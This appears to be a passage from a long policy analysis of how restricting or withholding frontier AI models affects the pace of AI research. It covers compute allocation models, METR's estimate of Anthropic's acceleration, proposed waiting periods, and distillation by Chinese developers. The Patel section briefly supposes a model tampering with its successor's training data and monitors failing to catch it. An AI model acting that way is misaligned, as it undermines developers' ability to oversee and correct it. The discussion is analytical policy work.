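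An appendix adds human labor to the model. If labor keeps growing while the growth of computing power halves, progress slows by less than half. The slowdown is about a third with Greenblatt's weights from the labor-and-compute formula, assuming that labor and computing power had grown equally fast before. But according to the paper, the same investment pays for both, so a developer that can't afford chips may not be able to afford researchers either.

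### How do developers divide their chips?

The crowding-out argument holds only if research could use the customers' chips. Anthropic's filing supports this, describing the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that serves research, model development, customers and internal use. It adds that demand has historically exceeded supply. The filing also warns that leased or dedicated infrastructure could prove poorly suited to the company's needs. Some chips that work well for running models may be less useful for training them, though much modern research also consists of running models, for example during reinforcement learning.

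How much computing power research could gain depends on how much customers use now. Gan collects several published estimates of how developers divide their spending on computing power. The last column below gives the labor-and-compute formula's result for the extreme case in which research gets all of the computing power.

| Developer and period | Share for research | Increase in research compute if it got the rest | Software progress |
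|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | 33% | 14% faster |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | 100% | 37% faster |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | 67% | 26% faster |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about 73%, including free users | 37% | 15% faster |

The 2026 figure for Anthropic comes from its accounts. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the company's computing bill for that half-year at $8.9 billion. Gan calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of it, down from at most 38% in 2025. The other 73% includes free users and staff who use Claude for office work, so the share for research is smaller and the possible gain larger. All of these are shares of spending rather than of chips, and they include some safety research.

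A developer that already uses most of its computing power for research has little to gain from turning customers away. Larsen and Dean's example split (19% for customers, 64% for capabilities research) implied a 12% gain, which is close to the lower results in the table. The split is fairly close to Anthropic's recent accounts, though it isn't an estimate for any developer.

### Gan's model of the division

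The formula gives a change in speed at one moment. Gan's model follows the division through time, and so can give a change in dates. A developer splits its computing power K among capabilities research, safety research and customers, and the three shares add up to one. Capability, F, rises from 0, when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems, to 1, when it surpasses human experts in every scientific field. If x is the share for capabilities research, capability rises at this speed:

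dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

φ(F) is how much a model of capability F helps research, and it grows tenfold as F rises from 0 to 1. The exponent means that four times the research compute only doubles the speed. Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months and that the developer starts by giving 50% of it to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Gan also assumes that this developer needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

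Because φ depends only on the capability reached, it cancels out when one compares two splits. The time T, in months, that the developer needs with a different research share x is then given by:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

If the research share falls from 50% to 25%, T is 22.1 months, only 4.1 months longer, because the slower developer reaches the later stages when it has more chips. Without growth in computing power, the delay would be 7.5 months. In a separate paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applies the same equations to competing laboratories and calculates that raising the research share from 50% to 51% saves just 0.11 months.

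The same equation can describe a ban on sales. If capabilities research takes over the customers' 45% of computing power, raising its share to 95%, the developer needs 14.6 months and finishes 3.4 months early.

Gan assumes that a developer gets its chips whether or not it has customers, so the argument covers only how customers crowd out research. Gan defends this assumption by pointing out that developers buy computing power long before they use it, so losing customers would affect construction only later. The assumption is reasonable for 18 months, given the contracts Anthropic has signed, but less so the longer a restriction lasts.

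### A cap on research compute

If customers and researchers compete for chips, a government could slow research by making companies reserve more chips for customers. Larsen and Dean propose a cap on the share of computing power that a company may use for capabilities research. They argue that a policy can slow AI only if it reduces the inputs to development, such as chips or labor, or makes companies use them less efficiently. A cap reduces the chips available for experiments and training. It also reduces labor, because the proposal counts AI coding agents that help with capabilities research as part of that research.

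Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI that does AI research produces better AI researchers, and progress becomes extremely fast. They consider a year too short to make AI safe and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

A rough calculation shows why the delay might be about a year. In their example, the cap would cut capabilities research from 64% to 15% of the company's compute. Software progress would immediately slow to 52% of its earlier speed, according to the labor-and-compute formula. But research compute would still grow along with the company's total. If the total doubles every six months, as Anthropic's spending recently did, research compute would return to its old level after about twelve and a half months and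 then grow as before. Development would eventually run about a year behind its old schedule. If the total doubled only once a year, the delay would be about two years.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on growth. A cap on research sends chips to customers, and if they paid much more in total, the company could buy more chips and the cap would lose some of its effect. With the price elasticity mentioned above, this is a small worry. In Larsen and Dean's second split, customers get 51% of computing power instead of 19%, but to sell that much more, the company would have to lower its prices so far that revenue rose by only about 9%. A government could also tighten the cap over time. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the government measure frontier capabilities, for instance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and use the results to adjust the minimum shares that companies must devote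 to things other than research.

Enforcement is harder because the same chips can serve customers or run research, which is also why one can crowd out the other. In Larsen and Dean's scheme, companies log every job on their chips, classify it and publish the totals, and an outside auditor checks them. A company could still rent chips elsewhere or label capabilities research as something else. Even customers' traffic isn't entirely separate from research, since in the example a tenth of it feeds back into training.

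### The first months and the later years

Gan's equation can also account for the funding argument, if lost sales slow the growth of computing power. The table shows how long the developer would need if it moved the chips serving customers to research but its total computing power grew more slowly from the first day. The last column repeats the calculation for a developer that would have needed 36 months if it had kept serving customers.

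| | 18-month path | 36-month path |
|---|---|---|
| Sales continue | 18 months | 36 months |
| Sales stop, computing power still doubles every 6 months | 14.6 months | 31.2 months |
| Sales stop, computing power doubles every 12 months | 17.6 months | 43.8 months |
| Sales stop, computing power stops growing | 23 months | 88 months |

On the short path, a ban on sales speeds up development unless the growth of computing power falls by more than half. On the long path, halving that growth delays the result by almost eight months. The customers' chips provide a one-time gain, while the loss from slower growth increases every month. Contracts for future chips make an early speed-up more likely, since they keep computing power growing for a year or more after sales stop.

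Anthropic's accounts suggest that a developer would later lose a lot of research funding if it turned customers away to free up chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's paying customers used computing power worth at most $2.4 billion. They paid $16.3 billion, almost twice the company's entire bill for computing power. Customers fund far more research than they crowd out if the developer can buy more computing power at ordinary prices. But if every data center is full and new ones take years to build, the chips serving customers may be the only extra ones it can get for research soon. Anthropic was between these two cases in the third quarter. It could get more capacity at short notice, but at a price that pushed it into an operating loss.

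A restriction that lasts a few months, or that leaves older models on sale, would probably speed up the developer's research slightly, if it had any effect. A ban on all sales for several years would probably slow it down. A restriction would start to slow research sooner at a developer that depends on sales and borrowed money than at one like Google, which can pay for research out of its other businesses.

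## How much a developer gains from using restricted models in its own research

A developer that withholds a model from the public loses revenue and frees some of its chips, but its own researchers can still use the model. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview at work while the company withheld it from the public. In a survey that Anthropic reported when it announced the model, staff estimated that it raised their productivity about fourfold. A developer with a model like this that rivals can't rent might pull ahead quickly. How quickly depends on how much the model actually speeds up research and on whether anyone makes the developer wait before using it.

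### A model that helps build its successor

When a developer finishes a model, its researchers use it to write code, for example to filter training data or make the chips calculate more efficiently. AI companies have used their models for such jobs for years, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A more capable model can also propose changes to the training method, run small experiments to test them, and report which ones worked. The researchers put the successful changes into the next large training run. The resulting model is better at all of these jobs, so the next round takes less time.

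Amodei calls this process recursive self-improvement, however much of the work AI does. In its extreme form, which he calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor without any human help or understanding, and the successor would do the same. AI can't do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon.

No step in the loop depends on customers, so a developer that keeps a model for internal use can complete the loop as fast as it would have otherwise, or slightly faster if it gives its researchers the chips that would have served customers.

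For the same reason, restricting the model helps the developer less than the model itself does. The developer would have had the model's help anyway. By withholding the model, it keeps that help from its rivals and avoids the work of preparing a release. Even a full release wouldn't give outsiders as much help from the model as the developer gets. AI forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), guesses that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do.

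### Why fourfold labor gives about twofold progress

Greenblatt worked out what would follow if the survey's fourfold figure were true. He took it to mean that Anthropic's staff did everything four times as fast while research compute stayed the same. Labor has an exponent of 0.55 in his labor-and-compute formula, so software progress would speed up by this factor:

4^0.55 ≈ 2.1

Researchers who come up with and program four times as many ideas in a week only double the pace of software progress, mostly because they have the same chips to test those ideas on. They can't run four times as many experiments of the same size, but progress still doubles because they can choose their experiments more carefully or make them smaller. For software progress to go four times as fast without more chips, the staff would have to work about 12 times as fast.

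Greenblatt estimates that a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which don't speed up when the staff do. Redwood Research therefore estimates that AI progress as a whole would be only 1.75 times as fast. Software progress alone would be 1.5 times as fast if the exponent for labor were 0.3 and 2.6 times as fast if it were 0.7, the lowest and highest values Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible.

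Greenblatt didn't believe the fourfold figure. He guessed about 1.55 times for Mythos Preview, which would make overall AI progress about 18% faster. He criticized Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about the survey, because "productivity" can mean very different things. A company where AI does 90% of the work, for example, isn't working ten times as fast, because its staff still need time to work out what the AI should do, and some of the AI's tasks may be ones that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

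### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By November there was better evidence than a survey, from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and went through internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

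Anthropic also showed METR its forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of the speed-up. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove anything non-public from the published assessment. METR had the right to disclose such cuts, and it reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions therefore also restricted access, since they kept rivals from learning how Anthropic makes its models.

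The main remaining public evidence is METR's measurement on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval reflects the uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding recent internal models also raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. He notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Withholding models can therefore hide an acceleration from outsiders while it is happening.

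When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's later acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Another possible explanation is that other developers have sped up less, as one would expect if companies keep their best AI research assistants to themselves. In that case, 1.9 could be right for Anthropic and 1.4 for developers as a group.

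METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so models may be improving more slowly at messier work.

The estimate deserves some trust despite the redactions. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a large acceleration, so the estimate probably doesn't just reflect their expectations. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

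Anthropic had also reached a similar figure privately. In an August report, it said publicly that the speed-up from AI had not yet reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, it called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR relied on Anthropic's data, so its figure isn't independent confirmation, but it shows that the company's published wording understated how close it was to a doubling.

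Anthropic's safety policy treats the doubling as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because, as Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. If it is right, Anthropic would be progressing at only about 1.2 times its old speed without AI, instead of 1.9 times.

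To have that effect, AI must speed up the staff far more than it speeds up progress. Cotra calculates that software progress must become roughly two to three times as fast for overall capabilities to improve twice as fast. She treats labor and research compute as equally important, so the speed-up in labor must be the square of the speed-up in software progress, or 4 to 9 times. She thinks today's figure may be nearer 10 because the faster pace has already used up many of the easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff have informally put the figure at about 12.

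Cotra finds this match surprisingly good, but it is weak support. If the staff really worked 12 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula implies software progress would be 3.9 times as fast and overall progress 2.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate. The difference could be explained by the growing difficulty of new discoveries, or by staff overestimating how much AI helps them, as Greenblatt suspected in April.

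Tadepalli thinks METR gave too much credit to AI and too little to research compute. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the developer has a strong reason to give them more chips for the tests. Suppose AI makes the staff 2.5 times as fast, and the developer also gives them 2.5 times as much research compute as they would otherwise have had. By Greenblatt's formula, the faster staff alone would make software progress 1.66 times as fast, and the extra compute alone would make it 1.51 times as fast. Together they would make it 2.5 times as fast.

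Based on the exponents, 55% of this gain comes from AI and 45% from the chips. If the 80% of Anthropic's acceleration that METR attributed to AI is split the same way, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and research compute for 36%. AI would also speed up the staff by much less than Cotra supposes, because with the extra chips, a labor speed-up of 2.5 is enough to double overall progress.

According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not growth in research compute. One Anthropic researcher described the staff as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

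For Tadepalli to be right, research compute must have grown faster than it did before the acceleration, when it was already growing fast. There is some sign that it has. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its bill for the first quarter was about $3.3 billion. If the two figures cover the same costs, spending tripled in half a year, while fourfold annual growth would only have doubled it. But part of the increase came from the high price of short-term capacity, and the accounts don't show how many of the new chips went to research.

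The price of chips also affects the calculation. Tadepalli assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last. If each one costs more, a developer will add fewer, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. According to Barlark, that share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional computing power rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic paid a lot more for capacity at short notice, but probably not that much more.

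This disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic added chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, then AI was also indirectly responsible for the chips' contribution, and METR's 80% could be right. But a rule that took the newest model away from researchers would leave them their chips, at least for a while, so the immediate loss would be closer to Tadepalli's smaller share. He therefore favors rules that limit research compute.

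### Making a developer wait

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On November 30, he proposed one way to do this, a legally required waiting period. A company that had trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could lengthen it substantially.

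The company could still sell the model in the meantime, so the rule would do roughly the opposite of the restriction on Mythos Preview.

Anthropic has also begun experimenting with a shorter delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models. No other company has to wait, so the delay puts only Anthropic at a disadvantage.

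A company could try to get around a waiting period by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater", by using a partly trained version before the period began (unless the rule covered those too), or by describing capabilities research as something else. A model that debugs the code for a safety test can also debug the code for a training run, and what the staff learn from one will help them with the other. Even an honest company could make up some of the lost time by running more copies of its older model.

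An inspector would therefore have to see what researchers do with a model from day to day. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators inside each frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. If the published figures distinguished between models, a sharp fall in the new model's share after each training run would suggest, but not prove, that a company was keeping to the rule.

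### How long the modeled delays are, and why

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomed both the proposal and the experiment, and used the group's forecasting model to estimate their effects. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays for two milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

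| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

A simple calculation shows why the delays come out at around these sizes. During a wait, research continues with the older model, so the developer loses only the difference between the two models. If w is the length of the wait and research goes m times as fast with the new model as with the old one, each wait costs:

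delay = w × (1 − 1/m)

Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If researchers wait 60 days to use a new model, they do work in that time that would have taken 40 days with it, so they lose 20 days. If they wait that long for every model, the developer is 60 days behind after three models and 120 days behind after six. With a 14-day wait, it loses about 5 days per model, or two weeks after three models and four weeks after six.

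These totals are close to Lifland's medians, although his model is much more complete. The automation of white-collar work is delayed more than the automation of AI research because it comes later, and the developer has to wait more times before reaching it.

The calculation also shows that a waiting period slows development more when AI does a larger share of the research, and that share is disputed. If a new model made research only 10% faster than the old one, a 60-day wait would set research back five or six days. If it made research ten times as fast, the same wait would set it back 54 days, almost as much as stopping work for the full 60 days. Supporters of a waiting period probably want this effect, since they worry most about the time when AI does nearly all of the research.

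Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, which means getting the model to behave as its developer intends. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. A 14-day waiting period has a larger effect, although six weeks is three times as long.

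The difference arises because Anthropic postponed one training run once and continued its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods, with the help of the models they already have, and use what they find in the delayed run. They can also use the idle chips to run experiments or train existing models further. By the formula above, getting the next model six weeks late would set research back two weeks if that model made research 1.5 times as fast, so in Lifland's model the developer must recover most of those two weeks.

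Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right. A company that releases a model six weeks late may lose a good part of its lead, even if the delay barely changes when AI can automate AI research.

These figures are all very uncertain. Lifland describes the results for the 60-to-90-day wait as medians of wide distributions. They also assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. If it covered only major new models, researchers could use the smaller improvements immediately and the delays would be shorter. The 14-day figures assume that the experiment continues for the whole period in which AI is taking over AI research, but Anthropic hasn't promised to continue it that long.

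Even if the medians are right, the delays are modest. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude could plausibly be close to fully automating the company's research by the end of 2027. A 60-to-90-day wait would move that date to around the end of February 2028. Lifland considers such a delay helpful but far too short, because he thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower development. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

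### Releasing a model before using it

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but wants the public to have the model during it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that no company be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the model has been available to the public for at least 90 days. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if it also sold Fable, the public version with more safeguards.

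Patel expects several benefits. Public use would show developers where their models misbehave, and they could correct this before the models helped to build anything. The public and governments would see how capable AI had become. It would also be harder for one company to gain great power by keeping its best models to itself. This matters to Patel because he predicts that the gap between internal and public models will otherwise widen.

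His rule would also slow research more than the 90 days alone would, because a company has to prepare a release before the 90 days can start. It has to build classifiers and user interfaces, arrange secure access through cloud providers, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for tasks that customers want but AI researchers don't need, such as designing slides or making animated videos. Patel argues that all of this takes effort away from the research loop. This is a disadvantage for a company that wants to win the race, but he considers it good for humanity.

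He doesn't estimate how large this effect is. Lawyers and press officers don't run experiments, so their work takes little away from research, but the additional training uses chips and researchers. Preparing a release may have a larger effect by lengthening the wait. If it took six weeks after training, the company would have to wait 132 days instead of 90. By the formula above, with models that each make research 1.5 times as fast, the company would lose 44 days per model instead of 30. Companies would try to shorten the wait by preparing the release while the model was still in training.

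One objection is that people could misuse the models. Mills reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their best internal models are too dangerous to release. A determined user might, for example, bypass the safeguards and get help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model shouldn't trust that model to build a more powerful one. If its monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a weapon, they can't be relied on to catch it tampering with its successor's training data.

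This is a good answer to worries about a model that its developer can't control, but it works less well for a model that behaves as intended and has dangerous knowledge about viruses. A public release exposes the model to everyone who wants to misuse it, while internal use exposes it to employees, whom the company can vet and watch. Patel sees the problems of public release as a subset of those that a company must solve before a model can safely build its successor. But a company could trust the model with its own research and still be unable to stop every malicious customer. Under his rule, it couldn't use the model for research until it could stop them, unless it was allowed to release a version without the dangerous knowledge.

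The rule could also encourage companies to release models too early. Now, a developer that delays a release loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model. Under Patel's rule, the delay would also hold up its next model, so a company that was behind its competitors would have a new reason to cut safety testing short. Patel says companies should take the time they need to make a model honest and build safeguards, but the rule would encourage them to rush, so it would need to come with tests that a model had to pass before release.

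Rivals could also benefit, as they would under any waiting period that binds only the developer. Patel suggests that the public version might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that America's adversaries couldn't use it to speed up their own work. This would keep rivals from gaining a better research assistant while the developer waits, but the public would have no way to see how good the model was at advanced AI research, the work that worries Patel most.

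Such exceptions would make the rule easier to evade. A company could price a model so high that almost nobody would buy it, or set its safeguards to send most requests to an older model, and then claim that the public had access. Fable 5's safeguards rerouted requests only rarely, but a law would have to limit how often this could happen, and someone would have to monitor compliance for the full 90 days.

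## What outsiders learn from released models, and what developers learn from outsiders

A rival that can use a new model can learn from it how to improve its own. Developers also learn from outsiders, who find methods and faults the developers might have missed. A restriction could therefore slow down the followers, but also deprive the leader of what outsiders would have found.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, analyzes whether openness speeds up AI development. Bostrom used "openness" mostly to mean publishing source code and writing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. Much of his argument also applies in reverse to restrictions.

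### Bostrom on openness and speed

Bostrom expected openness to help a little in the short term. Publishing existing research lets more people apply it at little extra cost, because any number of people can use the same algorithm. He thought the effect would be small because companies like Google, Facebook and Baidu already published much of their work. Leading developers now keep many methods secret, so the effect would probably be larger today.

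Over a longer period, Bostrom sees openness as having two opposing effects on new discoveries. Organizations that share their results duplicate less of each other's work. But if anyone can copy a discovery, the company that paid for it earns less from it and may invest less in the next one. Bostrom traces this second argument to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's work in the 1940s.

He also gave several reasons why companies would still invest. Copying takes time, so the inventor has a head start even without secrecy. A company that does its own research is better at understanding other people's. A company can also give a discovery away and sell something that goes with it, as software companies do when they charge for supporting a free program. And talented young researchers prefer employers that let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations. That last reason seems weaker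 now, since Epoch AI thinks the richest developers probably have the best researchers despite their secrecy.

Bostrom therefore couldn't say whether a rule that made every developer more open would speed up progress or slow it down. But he thought a single developer that chose to be more open would plausibly speed up AI, especially if it shared theory or methods rather than a finished product. He assumed, however, that the money this developer gave up would otherwise have gone to consumption, with no effect on technology. That assumption fails for a company like Anthropic, which spends its revenue mostly on computing power. Even if the assumption holds, an economic model Bostrom cites shows that free research from a philanthropist can slow growth by displacing too much commercial research.

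His long-term worry was more about safety than speed. Openness could narrow the gap between competitors around when very advanced AI arrives, and a leader with rivals close behind might skip any safety measure that caused a delay.

Bostrom's trade-off doesn't quite fit the sale of a closed model. In his analysis, a company can earn more from its discoveries by keeping them secret. A company that withholds a model from paying customers also protects its discoveries, but it gives up the income from those customers, which was the reason for protecting the discoveries.

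The trade-off fits open-weight models better. In July 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House official who works at OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage spending on frontier AI. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees. Strong free models reduce what the leading companies can charge, which leaves them less profit to reinvest and makes it harder to raise money. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, replies that open models also let everyone build on everyone else's work, and that this has been important historically. He thinks the loss of incentive would probably matter more if a government forced frontier developers to open their models. Bostrom makes a similar distinction between a general rule and one developer's choice.

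### How a release helps followers

Distillation depends most directly on access. In the original technique, from 2015, a student model learned to match the probabilities its teacher assigned to possible answers. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so followers train on the text of its answers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and put together 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Followers can also use the stronger model to invent tasks for reinforcement learning or to grade their own model's attempts.

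Limiting a model to a few vetted customers nearly prevents followers from distilling it. Excluding only some customers is much less effective. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese developers got access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with ordinary requests. If a developer withholds only its newest model, followers can still distill the older ones.

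Followers also study how a model behaves, such as how it plans a long task or when it searches the web, and then try to reproduce that behavior by other means. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, does this as well as distilling. Limiting who can use a model prevents most of this study, but rivals can still learn from public demonstrations and from what partners tell them. Developers can also hide part of a model's behavior without restricting who uses it. According to Lambert's earlier article, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Google stopped showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models, probably for fear of distillation.

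A developer helps its rivals just by announcing a result. Once they know that something is possible, they can spend money on it with less fear of failure, which Epoch AI compares to the first four-minute mile. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Restricting access to a model doesn't prevent this kind of help unless the developer also keeps quiet about its results. Anthropic helped its rivals in this way in April 2026 when it described what Claude Mythos Preview could do, although hardly anyone could use the model.

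Publishing methods is a separate decision from releasing a model. OpenAI published its methods for GPT-2 while withholding the full model, and a company can also sell a model while explaining almost nothing about how it works.

The remaining channels are leaks and theft. Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and they gossip. Limiting a model's customers doesn't prevent this, and it could make theft more attractive. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) pointed out that nobody in China could try Mythos, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. He listed algorithms and the unwritten know-how of training as likely targets, along with the weights. Howard (2023) had similarly argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that if regulation gives only a few companies full access to powerful models, everyone else who needs to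 compete will train their own models or steal existing ones.

How a restriction affects rival states therefore depends on developers' security. *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* argues that if very powerful AI comes soon, American companies' security will be inadequate and China will likely steal their models and algorithmic secrets. If so, keeping a model from customers would mainly slow rivals that don't steal.

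### DeepSeek's answer to o1

Several of these channels were open in the best-known case of a developer catching up. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, and guesses that training o1 took about ten times as many.

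OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, and accused DeepSeek of extracting it through the programming interface anyway. Lambert notes that DeepSeek released a reasoning model faster than many American companies did. Even if the accusation is true, access to o1 can't fully explain that speed, because those companies could use o1 just as easily. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that the approach worked, and it had invented methods of its own, including GRPO, a reinforcement learning technique.

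R1's own answers were then used to train smaller models, which allowed a cleaner test of what distillation transfers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A follower can copy much of a stronger model's ability this way, but only into a fairly large model of its own.

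### How much distillation happens, and how much it helps

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million responses from Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. A later disclosure attributed another 28.8 million, between April 22 and June 5, to operators linked to Alibaba. SCSP, an American policy group, includes the later figure in its totals in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, but cautions that all these counts are the company's allegations and have not been independently verified.

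*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. Later in September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes its spokesperson describing distillation as a common practice that American companies also use.

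Chinese developers clearly want Claude's answers, but how much they benefit from them is less clear. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax got 150 to 400 billion tokens from the exchanges in the February report, assuming each exchange produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used a dataset of about 20 billion tokens for one stage of its later training. The amount was therefore large enough to matter for those two companies, but he considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

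Training on more of a teacher model's answers doesn't always make a student model better. Lambert says researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, and nobody can reliably predict when this will happen. Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts, because the follower must generate those attempts on its own chips.

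Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of broad ability by several-fold, but less than tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for narrow skills. In tests with R1's answers, it was several-fold on science questions and more than a hundredfold on mathematics problems. A follower that mostly wants a good programming assistant may therefore lose more from a restriction than you would expect from its overall scores.

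The newest model also seems more useful to followers than older ones. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. Withholding only the newest model from the public would therefore put followers at some disadvantage, even if older ones stayed on sale.

An article on the blog Interconnected (no relation to Lambert's newsletter) predicts that this setback would be temporary. It argues that Chinese developers distill because they lack good training data. China has few companies that pay experts to write and check such data, but the business is low-margin and fairly easy to start. If American developers delayed or limited their releases, independent Chinese developers would be set back until they found other data. The article predicts less trouble for developers inside large technology companies, which have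 data from their other businesses.

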